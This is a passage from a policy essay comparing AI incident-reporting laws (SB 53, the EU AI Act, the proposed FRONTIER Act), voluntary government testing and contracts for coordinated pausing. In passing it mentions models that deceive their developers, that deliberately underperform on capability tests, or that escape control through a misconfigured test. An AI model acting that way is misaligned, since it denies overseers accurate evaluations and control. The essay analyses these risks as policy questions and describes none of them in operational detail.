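| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | A catastrophe; theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model that deceives its developer and so raises the risk of catastrophe | Broadly the same | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure |
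| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| What the public sees | Developers' safety frameworks and reports on new models; anonymous yearly totals of incidents from 2027 | Similar documents and yearly reports from the new office | Summaries of some safety documents, but not incident reports |
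| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's code of practice gives signatories more exact deadlines. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta did not, but it still has to obey the AI Act.

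The American triggers leave out most near-misses. Three of California's four triggers apply only if someone was hurt or a catastrophe happened. No account of the 2026 break-ins mentions an injury, so a company could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report them. The deception trigger might apply to some cases, but it excludes behaviour that a developer's test was designed to provoke.

The maximum fines also differ. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1 million in California, or about 13 minutes of revenue, and $1.2 billion in the EU. A company might still prefer to report an incident in California, because being caught hiding it could cost far more in lost customers than the fine.

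None of the three laws appears to require the authority that receives an incident report to warn other developers. A company could report a dangerous incident on time and in full, and its competitors might learn of it only from an anonymous total many months later. The laws require companies to tell an authority about incidents they would rather hide, but someone must still turn each report into a warning other engineers can use.

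### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would lower the threshold for reporting. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Trahan's office quoted a supporter who called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

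The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers it learns in training), even if nobody was hurt. They would also have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

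The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after it had good reason to believe one had occurred, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Other reports would go in confidence to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could ask to receive them. Congress and the president would get anonymous totals once a year from 2028. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million.

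Larger developers would have more duties. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. It would also send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The summary would cover the period before a model's release, which private tests of public models do not cover.

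A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The Under Secretary would receive each report at the same time as the company, so the company could not soften it first. The verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, but the company would still choose and pay it, which would give verifiers some reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

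The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This is the closest the bill comes to the NRC's power to shut a reactor. But the reporting provisions do not define "loss of control", and a company might say a model that reached the internet through a badly configured test never escaped its control. The provisions also do not give officials the power to demand the documents that would settle the question.

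The US Cyber Safety Review Board is a warning about public review bodies that lack legal backing. The government created it in 2022, modeled on aviation's accident investigators. The board published a severe report on Microsoft in 2024, but it could not compel evidence, and no law protected its existence. The government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks.

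The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to overriding the states and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. However, any member of the public could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence. The Under Secretary would not have to review the report, though, and the July bill does not protect an employee from dismissal for sending it.

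Congress has moved slowly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on keeping models contained to the FRONTIER Act and hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the AI bills that House committees had cleared over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service). Three other members published an outline of their own legislation the same day (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

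### Voluntary testing by governments

Until Congress acts, federal testing depends on agreements that companies can leave. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024 with the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI followed in May 2026. A House committee voted in June to advance a measure that would establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The measure would make the centre harder to abolish, but companies would still not have to submit their models for testing.

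This kind of testing lets government experts examine a model before an accident, which an incident report does not. They can also examine several companies' models and notice a shared flaw. But the agreements do less for accountability than for verification, because a company that dislikes the results can release the model anyway, and the public may never learn of the disagreement.

### Coordinated pausing

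Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme links warnings to action. When one developer's model fails a test, the other developers pause similar work too. If only the company that found the danger stopped, it would fall behind because it had tested honestly. When everyone stops, it loses much less, so it has less reason to avoid testing or hide a bad result. A company that is already behind gains some time if the leader has to stop.

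That last effect can make developers disagree about when to pause. Suppose one developer's model fails a hacking test and a rival is three months behind. If the rival only has to pause work on models of the same ability, it can use the three months to catch up. If it has to stop immediately, the gap stays the same, but the rival must halt work on a model that is not yet dangerous. The leader will prefer that the rival stop immediately, while the rival will prefer to keep working until its model reaches the same ability.

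The four versions that Felstead compares, from voluntary pauses to a legal requirement, also differ in how enforceable they would be. A company that ignores a voluntary pause faces only public criticism, whereas its competitors could enforce a contract. A shared auditor makes it harder for a company to hide a failed test, without other companies needing to see its model. A law can bind developers that would never have signed an agreement. Firmer arrangements make a failed test harder to ignore, but they can also do more damage if the test is wrong.

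### What a contract between developers would need

No frontier developers appear to have signed a contract to pause together. Such a contract could violate antitrust law, and courts do not enforce illegal agreements. If Congress removed that obstacle, the companies would still have to settle four matters.

The first is the threshold, which has to be specific because each company could deny that its own model was "a dangerous model." A usable clause might apply to any model that takes over a specified test network in at least three of ten attempts, with its safeguards off and a fixed computing budget. The parties would have to replace the test regularly as models improved, and guard against a model that deliberately performs badly or a developer that gives it poor tools.

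The contract also needs an inspector with access to unreleased models, training records and staff. The inspector should be able to tell every party that a pause has begun without explaining how the failed model works. If the companies could dismiss the inspector at any time, that threat might influence the findings, so the contract should set a fixed term and require all parties to agree on a replacement.

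The remedy has to cost a company more than it gains by cheating. Let *G* be the gain from breaking the pause, *q* the chance that the inspector notices and *D* the damages. A company that cares only about money will comply if

*qD* > *G*

If releasing a model three months early is worth $1 billion and the inspector would notice half the time, damages must exceed $2 billion to deter the early release. If the inspector would notice nine times in ten, about $1.1 billion is enough. Better inspection therefore allows smaller damages, just as better detection makes an informal promise easier to keep.

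American contract law makes the larger figure hard to collect. Courts enforce damages fixed in advance if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, but generally not if they are a penalty meant to deter a breach. If the honest companies lost $1 billion, a clause setting damages at $2 billion might be unenforceable. The companies could instead ask for an immediate court order to stop the training run or release. That would protect them better than money, since damages paid two years later would not undo a decisive lead. A law could avoid the rule against penalties by setting a fine high enough to deter cheating.

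Finally, the contract needs an exit rule. Few companies would sign a contract they could never leave, but a company free to leave at any time would do so as soon as a pause became expensive. A reasonable compromise might let companies withdraw on 90 days' notice, except during a pause. It might also end each pause after 60 days unless the inspector found that the danger remained.

The companies would also want to be able to resume paused work if a developer outside the contract released an equally capable model. That is understandable, but it would let one reckless outsider end the pause for all of them. The contract could limit this risk by letting them resume only the work needed to defend against the outsider's model.

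Even a strict contract would not fully resolve the accountability objection. Hospitals and other outsiders normally cannot enforce a contract they did not sign, and the companies could agree to waive a breach. Publishing the threshold and the length of each pause would at least let outsiders judge whether the companies were keeping their commitments.

### The reply from defenders of private channels

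Defenders of private channels, including the Frontier Model Forum, reply that legal duties can make companies share less. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the 72-hour period begins when a developer has facts that give it good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and a rival's private warning could supply those facts. A cautious lawyer might then prefer that the company not receive the warning, since the company could be fined for failing to understand it quickly enough.

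Lawmakers could fix this problem without abandoning the duty. They could start the reporting deadline when the recipient confirms the incident in its own records, provided the recipient investigates promptly. They could also bar regulators from using the warning itself as evidence against the sender. Aviation rules similarly protect honest mistakes while still requiring airlines to report accidents.

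The Forum also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports, because companies may not yet know the cause. Anthropic had to correct its first account of its break-ins, which supports this. Under the EU's code, companies submit a short first report and fuller ones later, which deals with the problem fairly well. But an agency needs staff who can understand the reports, and the Forum is right that a duty to report an incident does not give anyone the ability to respond to it.

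Publicity can also do harm, because a published jailbreak may reach attackers before every developer has blocked it. Software security partly solves this problem by having the finder tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. This works less well for AI because a developer may block one wording and leave the underlying weakness in place. A public report could leave out the prompts and still disclose that a model gave dangerous help with biology, how long the problem lasted and whether the developer had fixed it.

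Law is also slow. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act in January 2027, the Under Secretary would have about six months to set up the reporting system, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. Several generations of models could appear in that time. In July, Irregular warned its customers within days of learning about the fault in its test environments. But that warning depended on one supplier being willing and able to send it, whereas a law applies even to a company that would rather say nothing.

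### The four channels compared

| | Speed | Candour | Coverage | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private sharing | Hours or days, if the sender is willing | Good for common threats, poor for embarrassing faults and plans | Members and personal contacts | Recipients can test a jailbreak but not a claim about an unreleased model | Mainly loss of trust |
| Confidential report to government | One to 15 days under the main deadlines | Better if the law protects honest reporters | Every developer that the law reaches | Good only if officials can inspect models and records | Fines for silence |
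| Public reporting | Days to months | Companies choose their words carefully | Everyone, including attackers | Outside experts can check whatever evidence appears | Public pressure, and fines if a law requires the report |
| Binding agreement | Slow to negotiate, quick once a threshold is crossed | Depends less on goodwill if an inspector has access | Signatories, or everyone subject to a law | Potentially the strongest | Damages, court orders or suspension |

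The Frontier Model Forum's exchange reaches six companies, whereas the EU's rules apply to any developer that offers a sufficiently powerful model in Europe, including Chinese developers. But the EU cannot easily inspect a data centre in China, so it cannot check every developer its rules cover.

The channels also suit different stages of the same problem. If an engineer finds a prompt that makes several companies' models help with a biological weapon, her company should warn the other affected companies, including any outside the Forum, the same day. It should tell a government body soon afterwards, so that someone without a commercial interest can check whether they all fixed the flaw. The public can safely learn about the flaw later, without seeing the prompt. If one of the companies refuses to act, only a contract or a law can compel it to fix the flaw.
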